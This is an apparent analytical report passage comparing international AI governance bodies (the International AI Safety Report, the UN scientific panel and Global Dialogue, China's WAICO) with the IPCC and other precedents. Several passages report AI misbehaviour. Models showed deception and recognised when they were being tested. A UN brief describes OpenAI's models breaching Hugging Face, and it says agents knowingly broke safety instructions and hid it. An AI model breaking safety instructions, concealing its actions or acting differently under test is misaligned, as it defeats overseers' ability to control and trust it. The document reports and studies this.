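The IPCC's best-known finding is that people have warmed the climate. Its first report, in 1990, concluded that the warming so far might be natural. By 1995 the scientists were more confident, and their draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected at the approval meeting in Madrid. After a long argument over the wording, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, suggested "discernible", and the governments agreed. Ben Santer, who had led work on the underlying chapter, then edited it to match the summary, and opponents of climate policy accused him of tampering with the science.

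In later reports, the IPCC used the likelihood scale, judging it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause. In 2021 all 195 member governments approved a sentence calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal". The sentence was based on an estimate that people had warmed the planet by 1.07°C since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C.

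The International AI Safety Report's findings on biological weapons changed much faster than the IPCC's findings. The May 2024 report found no clear evidence that AI models gave malicious people more help than the internet did, though few studies existed. The January 2025 report said new models could write instructions for making pathogens that were better than plans by experts with doctorates, but it was still unclear how useful the instructions would be to novices. The February 2026 report said several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

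The evidence for the 2026 finding came largely from developers' tests of their own models. Outside specialists read an early draft. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then read the whole text, and the Report's writers decided which suggestions to adopt. The companies included Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both released models with such safeguards. The Report lists the reviewers but does not print their comments, so a reader cannot check whether a company's comments softened a sentence about its own products.

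The phrase "could not rule out" is also hard to use because it might describe a chance of one in a thousand or one in three. An IPCC author would have had to state at least a level of confidence, and governments would then have argued over the sentence. The United States would have had an interest in protecting its companies, and other delegations could have asked for test results that the companies keep secret. The final wording might have been weaker and would have taken longer to agree on, but more governments would have had to defend it.

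### What the Report kept and what it dropped

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | Documented reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Published research, including much that is not peer-reviewed | The field moves too fast to wait for peer review |
| Policy | No recommendations | No recommendations | No difference |
| Nominated experts | Can become authors | Advise the authors | Bengio wanted the writers to have "complete independence" |
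| Final text | Governments approve the summary | The chair decides | The same wish for independence |
| Organisation | Permanent intergovernmental body | Secretariat inside a British government institute | Britain offered it until governments agree on an international home |
| Uncertainty | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary language, with disagreements noted | None |
| Cycle | Five to seven years | About a year, with updates | Important changes can happen within months or weeks |

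The lack of formal confidence terms is the hardest omission to explain, because the IPCC's confidence scale does not need probabilities. The Report could rate the evidence on biological weapons or cyberattacks as limited or robust, and the experts' agreement as low or high. Estimating probabilities would be difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios of AI catastrophe. Engineers can do this for nuclear reactors because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

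The IPCC's formal terms did not prevent an error in its 2007 report, which wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF that no journal had reviewed. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after publication. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

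The council judged the IPCC's process a success overall. But it found that the authors had not dealt properly with reviewers who questioned the glacier claim, and that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. It recommended stronger review editors, clearer labels for sources that were not peer-reviewed, a conflict-of-interest policy and a faster way to correct errors. It also wanted governments to send written comments before approval meetings, so that they would have less to argue about there. The IPCC adopted many of these changes over the next two years.

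The council's findings apply even more strongly to the International AI Safety Report, which relies much more on company documents and unreviewed papers. According to Bommasani, who helped write both editions, the writers choose such sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. A new edition could probably correct an error within a year. But nobody outside the project has examined the Report's procedures as the council examined the IPCC's. The Carnegie study comes closest, but one of its two lead authors, Claire Dennis, is also listed among the 2025 edition's secretariat staff.

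### Whether governments should own the text

The main argument for leaving governments out of the drafting is speed. The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. A report published every six years would do little to help them with this dilemma. Bengio's team also did not need any government's permission to publish, so the United States could not delay the second edition when it withdrew its support. IPCC members, by contrast, have failed at six meetings to agree on when their next reports should appear.

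Independence should also make the Report more candid. Pouget and colleagues expect governments to interfere most where the science is least certain, as it is in forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They note that critics accuse the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise.

The argument for having governments negotiate the summary is that scientists alone cannot give a report political weight. Officials who have spent days negotiating a summary know what is in it and have already accepted it on their government's behalf. In the Paris Agreement talks of 2015, governments invited the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming. They approved the summary in October 2018, and a week after its publication British ministers asked their official advisers whether the country needed a tougher emissions target. Parliament adopted one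 in June 2019. Government decisions that followed so directly from the International AI Safety Report are harder to find, though the Report is also much newer.

However, a government that approves a summary can still disown its findings. Two months after approving the summary on 1.5°C, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at a climate conference in Katowice. Approval probably has more effect on undecided governments, because they cannot easily claim that foreigners wrote the science without them.

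Limited international participation and British control are real weaknesses of the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues point out that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part and that Britain alone wrote the procedures. Britain also chose the chair, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The updates and the second edition state that the advisers "provided technical feedback only", a smaller formal role than before, and that the panel endorses no particular policy.

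Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single report can be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they propose two. The UN would run a slower assessment of AI's benefits and risks, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. An independent body of scientists would continue to write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI and feed it into the UN's work.

No ideal host was found for the yearly report. The safety institutes had the expertise but represented few countries. The OECD had long produced yearly technical reports, but China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had wider membership but often relied on project funding. The British government had promised to provide the secretariat until a long-term home was found, and a year later, in February 2026, its AI Safety Institute was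 still doing so under a new name.

The Report resembles the IPCC less than it does another UN body described in the Carnegie study, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. The committee asks governments for data and for comments on drafts but does not need their approval. Pouget and colleagues think this works because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about the economic benefits of nuclear technology. They doubt it would work for AI at the UN.

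The Stern Review is an even closer precedent, and a British one. In 2005 the Treasury asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. He published his findings about fifteen months later, roughly as long as Bengio took to produce the first full edition. Each man led a team with a government secretariat and put his own name to the result. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review as proof that a report from outside the UN can influence the UN's work without any formal link. Ministers did not name it as a model, so the similarity may reflect only how British governments usually commission independent advice.

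Sunak said he wanted an international scientific consensus, but the Report does not try to create one. The first edition states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Bommasani argues that this is the right choice. He calls the Report the best available synthesis of evidence but notes that producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He would leave forming a consensus to NeurIPS, the largest conference of AI researchers, which could start with small trials based on the IPCC's methods. His concern about workload is reasonable, but as he acknowledges, NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. IPCC authors also reach agreement in repeated meetings over several years, which would be hard to match at a week-long conference.

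### Critics of the focus on risk and technology

Ireland's complaint about the negative tone of the interim report reflects a wider disagreement. Many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues warn that these governments may ignore a report that leaves the benefits out. The IPCC has an easier task because few governments want climate change, the side effect of burning fuel that it studies.

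The Report's writers reply that it was never meant to cover everything. The first edition acknowledges AI's benefits and argues that people will enjoy them fully only if the risks are managed. Bengio answers those who find the risks fanciful by pointing to recent evidence. Before the second edition appeared, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Models had since shown early signs of deception and of recognising when they were being tested. That is a good reason to study the risks, but it does not satisfy governments that want a similar assessment of the benefits.

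In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology criticised the first edition's treatment of risk. He argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, the organisation that employs them and the law. A hospital could use a reliable model dangerously if its staff had no time to check the answers. He complained that the writers concentrated on technical fixes to models and did not explain how they had chosen their list of risks or whether it was complete. He credited them with recommending methods from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies such failures, but noted that the executive summary left this recommendation out.

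His complaint about the list illustrates a consequence of omitting the IPCC's first step, in which governments approve an outline in public and everyone can see who decided what the report would cover. Bengio consulted widely before he narrowed the second edition, but he made the decision himself, and the risks he dropped, such as bias and privacy, concern many people who already use AI.

In the second edition, the writers moved some way towards Dobbe's position on the technical framing. He was one of its informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him about system safety, was one of its core writers. The edition has sections on institutional challenges and on building society's resilience, as well as on technical safeguards.

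Some contributors would also like the Report to do more for policymakers. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing between them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report and a former White House science official, also saw a gap between the evidence and the decisions legislators have to make. The IPCC's third working group already does something similar by comparing the costs and effects of different ways to reduce emissions.

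## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to assess AI as a whole while an independent team kept writing a yearly report on its risks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel for the broader assessment and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could discuss the panel's findings. The experts who had recommended the two bodies compared them to the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, but the AI bodies are not based on a treaty.

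### How the idea reached the General Assembly

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) argued for using the UN because most countries were missing from the alternatives. It examined seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, had joined none.

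The experts recommended a panel of volunteer scientists that would publish a yearly survey of AI, quarterly papers on how AI could help poorer countries develop, and extra reports when new risks appeared. They named two precedents for it, the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation. They also wanted a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments would compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. They called the link between the panel and the dialogue "comparable to the relationship between IPCC and the United Nations Climate Change Conference".

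On 22 September 2024, the same month the experts published their report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology in which governments promised to create the panel and the dialogue. Governments took another eleven months to agree on the details, settling on one dialogue a year instead of two and letting the panel decide how many extra papers to write. Their list of subjects for the dialogue does not include incidents.

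### Bargaining over independence

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its experts. Rich countries opposed any arrangement that might let governments influence the findings. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, which pay for much AI research, and from UN agencies, which were competing for money and mandates.

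In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could amend the panel's drafts and approve the final text, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. This would have given the reports some of the political weight of the IPCC's without letting one country hold them up. Governments did not adopt this proposal. According to Oweke, they could not agree on detailed working rules either, so they passed a vague resolution.

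The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, but at the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### What the resolution set up

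The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

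The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue lasts at most two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and admits companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for the Dialogue, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

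The resolution provides no new budget, so the Secretary-General has to find staff within the UN's existing resources. Donors can add voluntary contributions as long as these are public. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to the UN's technology office alone. That office nevertheless coordinates it, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The office does not direct the scientific work, and the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

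### Choosing forty people

The UN opened applications for the panel on 25 September 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, about 65 for each place. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the Assembly. The resolution required him to weigh expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations, and to include no more than two people of the same nationality. He chose 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

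When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the scientific panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

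Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to a leading state-owned bank. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. The IPCC's member governments set such rules themselves, but governments had not done so for the UN panel and could only ask its scientists to write them.

The members met for the first time on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs.

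### The comparison with the climate bodies

| | IPCC and climate conferences | UN panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific task | Assess published research | Assess published research |
| Policy advice | "Never policy-prescriptive" | "Non-prescriptive" |
| Writers | Hundreds of volunteer authors, chosen by an elected bureau | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' part in the reports | Approve the outline, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | None after appointing the members |
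| Time for a full assessment | Five to seven years | One year |
| Meeting that uses the science | Yearly conference of the parties to a treaty | Two-day meeting open to every state and to outsiders |
| What the meeting can produce | Decisions, and new agreements for states to ratify | A summary by the co-chairs |

The phrase about policy is close enough to the IPCC's to count as copying, and the advisory body had named the IPCC. But governments do not approve the panel's text, as they do the IPCC's, and that approval is the IPCC's most distinctive feature. In this respect the panel is closer to the UN's radiation committee, which the General Assembly created in 1955 and which reports to it every year. The committee differs from the panel in that its members are states, which choose the scientists.

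The panel took its method of handling disagreement from the advisory body rather than from either of the other two bodies. Its preliminary report includes the statement that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document", the exact words the advisory body had used in 2024. Members of both groups affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". The panel adopted this method even though it is permanent and is supposed to avoid policy proposals, while the advisory body was a temporary group that wrote them.

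The UN's AI arrangement has no counterpart to the 1992 climate convention, whose parties report their emissions and negotiate at yearly conferences. Under the Paris Agreement, they also use the IPCC's findings to review their collective progress every five years, so scientists' work informs the negotiations. Governments take on no duties by attending the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs' summary does not bind them.

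The IPCC also began without a treaty, but climate negotiations followed its first report. The resolution on AI has one weak equivalent, a requirement that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact later that year. Governments could use the review to ask for more, but the resolution does not oblige them to.

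### The preliminary report

The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its main warning is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

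Much of the report concerns matters that the Bletchley process had left aside. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent. Developers build and test models in a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use, and models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified.

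The panel also reports conflicting evidence. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel suggests that institutions explain the difference. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in method and in the workers they cover.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel's text sometimes comes close to recommending them. On languages, for example, the panel writes that "proactive investment is needed", and it suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help". Government delegates at an IPCC approval meeting would probably have questioned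 both phrases.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

Critics have questioned the panel's independence more than its findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel has not shown how it understands or secures its independence. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

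Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a sentence, and it would be hard to recruit 40 AI experts with no connection to the industry. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests when they apply and after they are appointed, whereas the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than twenty years after its founding. But the resolution does not require the panel to publish these disclosures, or say who decides when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a member from a subject. Governments that wanted no influence over the panel also gave up the means to settle these questions.

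### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used its power to publish shorter papers on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It issued a brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that summer. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

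Researchers had long said that this would take a system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. The panel judged that all three were present. The simplest lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

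The brief draws its precedents from industry. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, cited the incident reports, outside scrutiny and layered safeguards already used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warned that these measures may not be enough for more capable agents.

The UN's AI panel published within months of the event it described, partly by releasing an unedited version. An IPCC assessment could not have appeared that quickly. Oweke notes that the AI panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. Two days after the release, Bengio spoke to the Security Council about keeping AI under human control. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues list briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as coming before then.

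### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first full session of the Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Bletchley summit had 28 countries. The Dialogue did well by the test the advisory body had set in 2024, which was to count who was missing.

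Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", ITU reported. He was referring to the two-month conference in 1945 where governments wrote a treaty, the UN Charter. The Geneva meeting instead led to a summary, which the co-chairs published weeks later. It covers the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children and the need for cooperation.

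The organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computers, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. The advisory body had tried to address both priorities, but a meeting with 163 delegations will tend to follow the governments. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion whose participants thought the Geneva talks abstract, though several saw them as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance.

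Days before the Dialogue, the ITU launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to extend internet access. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs the new commission and has also co-chaired the older one.

### Two assessments with one chair

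Bengio now leads both the International AI Safety Report, which Britain sponsors, and the UN panel. The United Nations argues in its *FAQ* that the panel does not duplicate existing work because it is the first global scientific body devoted to AI and produces continuing assessments rather than "one-off reports". This does not rule out overlap with the International AI Safety Report, which has had two full editions and several updates.

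The two reports do overlap on advanced AI. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, and both discuss models that deceive people or detect when someone is testing them. The panel's brief on loss of control clearly falls within the other report's subject. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a clearer division, but it did not come about because the UN's assessment is also yearly and independent.

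The panel and the International AI Safety Report differ in scope and readership. The report's second edition dropped bias, privacy and environmental damage, while the panel covers these along with farming, schools and health care. More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, so it can go deeper into technical questions than the panel's 40 members, who must cover a wider range of subjects. The panel reports to all the UN's members and publishes its executive summary in the UN's six official languages.

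A shared chair makes it easier to divide the work, and Bengio has already narrowed one report to make room for the other. But it also leaves a government that distrusts his judgment without a second opinion, and makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than it would be if they had different chairs. Ressa's role as co-chair and the panel's need for broad consensus limit his influence on the UN side. It would be sensible to leave frontier risks mainly to the larger team, so that the panel has more time for subjects on which few others collect evidence from poor countries.

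### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier. The other founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. No major Western democracy joined.

Unlike most AI institutions created since 2023, WAICO has a founding agreement, a headquarters and member states, as the IAEA and CERN do. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders have announced no inspections, shared laboratory or scientific assessment. The most concrete offer is Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years,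 according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The offer matches what governments had asked for in Geneva.

The organisation's founders invoked the UN Charter, whose purposes the agreement promises to uphold, and the wishes of the Global South (developing countries), rather than presenting it as an IAEA or a CERN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, who attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in 2023.

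The founders did not mention a closer model from recent Chinese diplomacy. In May 2025, 33 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation, another body that China proposed and hosts. Most of the signatories were also developing countries. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier, had 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany. The bank had money to lend, which may have attracted the richer countries.

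Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw WAICO as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously, within a week of the signing, at a forum that an American research organisation helps to run. Some added that China's practical help to other countries has come more through AI models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

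### The American position

The United States joined the consensus to create the UN panel in August 2025, but voted against appointing its members six months later. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Trump opposes any global control of AI, and his administration treats the UN's work on AI as a step towards regulation, even though the panel cannot control anything and two of its members are American.

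The United States has preferred groups that it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the group had 24 signatories by the summer. Tanner and colleagues report that members get no published set of rules and that many hope mainly to keep their access to American models. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the agreement for China's organisation in July.

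The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, which will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and can decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States could still weaken them by withholding money, because both depend on the UN's existing budget and on donors.

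## Why some models were copied and others were not

The UN's scientific panel copied the IPCC's neutrality on policy but not the government approval that gives IPCC reports their political weight. Most founders of AI bodies since 2020 also copied only parts of their models. The last row of the table lists the inspectorate that politicians and companies called for in 2023 but nobody set up.

| Institution | Precedent its founders named | What they copied | What they left out | Whose consent they needed |
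|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | IPCC | Wording of its mandate | Line-by-line approval, open membership | G7 governments |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | OECD AI principles | Those principles and, without naming them, companies' promises to the White House | Complaint offices and outside examiners, which the OECD uses elsewhere | G7 governments; each company that reports |
| AI summits, from 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process, Global Partnership | Small meetings of leaders | The G7's fixed membership | Each host and its guests |
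| National AI institutes, from 2023 | Vaccine Taskforce (Britain), NIST's record (United States) | Investor as chair; voluntary work with industry | Large orders; agreed units of measurement | One government each; companies that give access |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | IPCC | Review of existing research, no policy advice | Government approval, fixed terms for confidence | Britain and the chair |
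| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European Convention on Human Rights, Convention 108 | Remedies, openness to other continents | A court, automatic coverage of companies | Negotiating states, then each state that ratifies |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | IPCC, radiation committee, climate conferences | Neutral reports, a yearly meeting | Government approval, a treaty | The General Assembly |
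| EU gigafactories, from 2025 | CERN | Joint spending on large machines | A treaty, dues by national income, a duty to publish | The EU, participating states and investors |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | UN Charter | Its purposes | An enforcement body (none announced) | 29 founding states |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic, 2026 | Bank supervision | Staff who work inside the company | Power to stop an activity | Anthropic and METR |
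| US-China incident channel, agreed in 2026 | None in the official texts | Nothing documented | Published list of events to report | The two presidents |
| Inspectorate for frontier AI | IAEA | Not built | Not built | The United States and China above all |

The founders mostly copied wording, working methods and forms of membership, but they left out almost every power to force anyone to act. There are seven competing explanations, and none fits every row.

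### Sovereignty

Governments dislike admitting foreign officials to sensitive sites. This reluctance is a good explanation for the absence of an international AI inspectorate, whose staff would have entered data centres that may also do military work, and for the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's convention. It is a poor explanation for the absence of an international AI laboratory, because a laboratory with rules like CERN's would have required governments to spend a lot of money but give up little control.

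Concern for sovereignty also does not explain why line-by-line approval was not copied for AI. Such approval protects governments, so those anxious about their sovereignty should have insisted on it. Instead, Britain gave Yoshua Bengio the final say over the Safety Report, and the General Assembly gave itself no say over the UN panel's text.

Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections when they got enough in return. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I arms treaty let American and Russian inspectors stay around the clock at some of each other's facilities and check every vehicle and container large enough to hold a weapon limited by the treaty. Each side gained the same access it gave. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspectorate offered governments no such exchange.

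### American and Chinese consent

An inspectorate for frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, so either could stop it by staying away. If their consent was decisive, governments should have succeeded mainly in creating institutions that neither country could block. Several cases fit this explanation. Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report without American backing, and the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI even though the United States voted against it. Where founders wanted the United States to join, they made concessions, narrowing the mandate of the Global Partnership on AI and letting each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention choose how to deal with private companies.

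The laboratory is again hard to explain, because European governments could have pooled their money without anyone's permission and had been hearing the idea since 2018. The change of government in Washington also does not explain everything, because the Biden administration, which was friendlier to international cooperation, did not propose an inspectorate either.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by keeping the bomb from spreading. In Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick add that countries wanting civil nuclear technology accepted strict conditions because they had no other supplier.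 With AI, a government that dislikes American conditions can turn to China, whose companies let anyone download some of their best models.

### Verification

Governments have little reason to accept a limit if they cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping it. On this reasoning, no government would agree to restrict training, and the United States and China would start with something as simple as incident notices. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz cites, fits this explanation. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more trust its owners needed before sharing it, because explaining it could expose secrets.

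Yet governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union broke it. The difficulty of verification therefore cannot explain why there is no treaty on dangerous AI, though it could explain why such a treaty might fail.

The problem may also be easier than governments have assumed. According to Hatz's summary, Baker argues that they could make it no harder than problems arms control has handled before if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious because chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. Governments have not announced talks even on counting the chips that companies would willingly declare.

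### Disagreement about the risk

Diplomats at Bletchley signed a common text even though they disagreed about whether AI could threaten human survival. Klein and Patrick observe that the existential danger is still theoretical and that AI does not yet pose a mutual threat like the one that pushed the superpowers into arms control. That helps explain the vague declarations, the broad mandates and the lack of binding limits.

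Scientific disagreement should make a scientific panel easier to found, because governments that are unsure of the facts can still agree to have them assessed. The IPCC began in 1988, and its first report, two years later, said that the warming so far might be natural. Governments likewise commissioned two scientific assessments of AI, which are among the closest copies in the table.

If doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle to binding limits, governments should have moved closer to them as the evidence grew between 2023 and 2026. In those years, several companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the summits turned from safety to investment and adoption. Only the American and Chinese talks of 2026 moved toward binding limits, and they produced none.

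### Knowledge held by companies

Only the developers know in detail how they train their models, so the Hiroshima code relies on companies' own reports, and the national institutes need permission to test models. For the same reason, Bengio's International AI Safety Report relies on company documents more than an IPCC report would.

Companies in other industries also have secrets, and governments still inspect them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial plants. Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the biological weapons talks, where the United States rejected a verification scheme partly to protect proprietary information. A company's proprietary knowledge prevents inspection only if its government allows that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without needing to know how the company had built them.

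The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, is a precedent for giving companies a formal role. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to its yearly conference. Klein and Patrick suggest this model as an alternative to bodies made up only of governments. None of the founders in the table copied it, although many wanted companies and civil society involved.

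### An existing host

The founders usually built inside an organisation they already had and adopted its usual methods, which explains more of the cases than any other factor. The Council of Europe, which writes treaties, wrote one on AI. The OECD sends out questionnaires, and it created one for the Hiroshima code. NIST convenes companies to draft voluntary standards, and it convened a consortium for AI. The European Union bought computing time through the agency that already bought its supercomputers.

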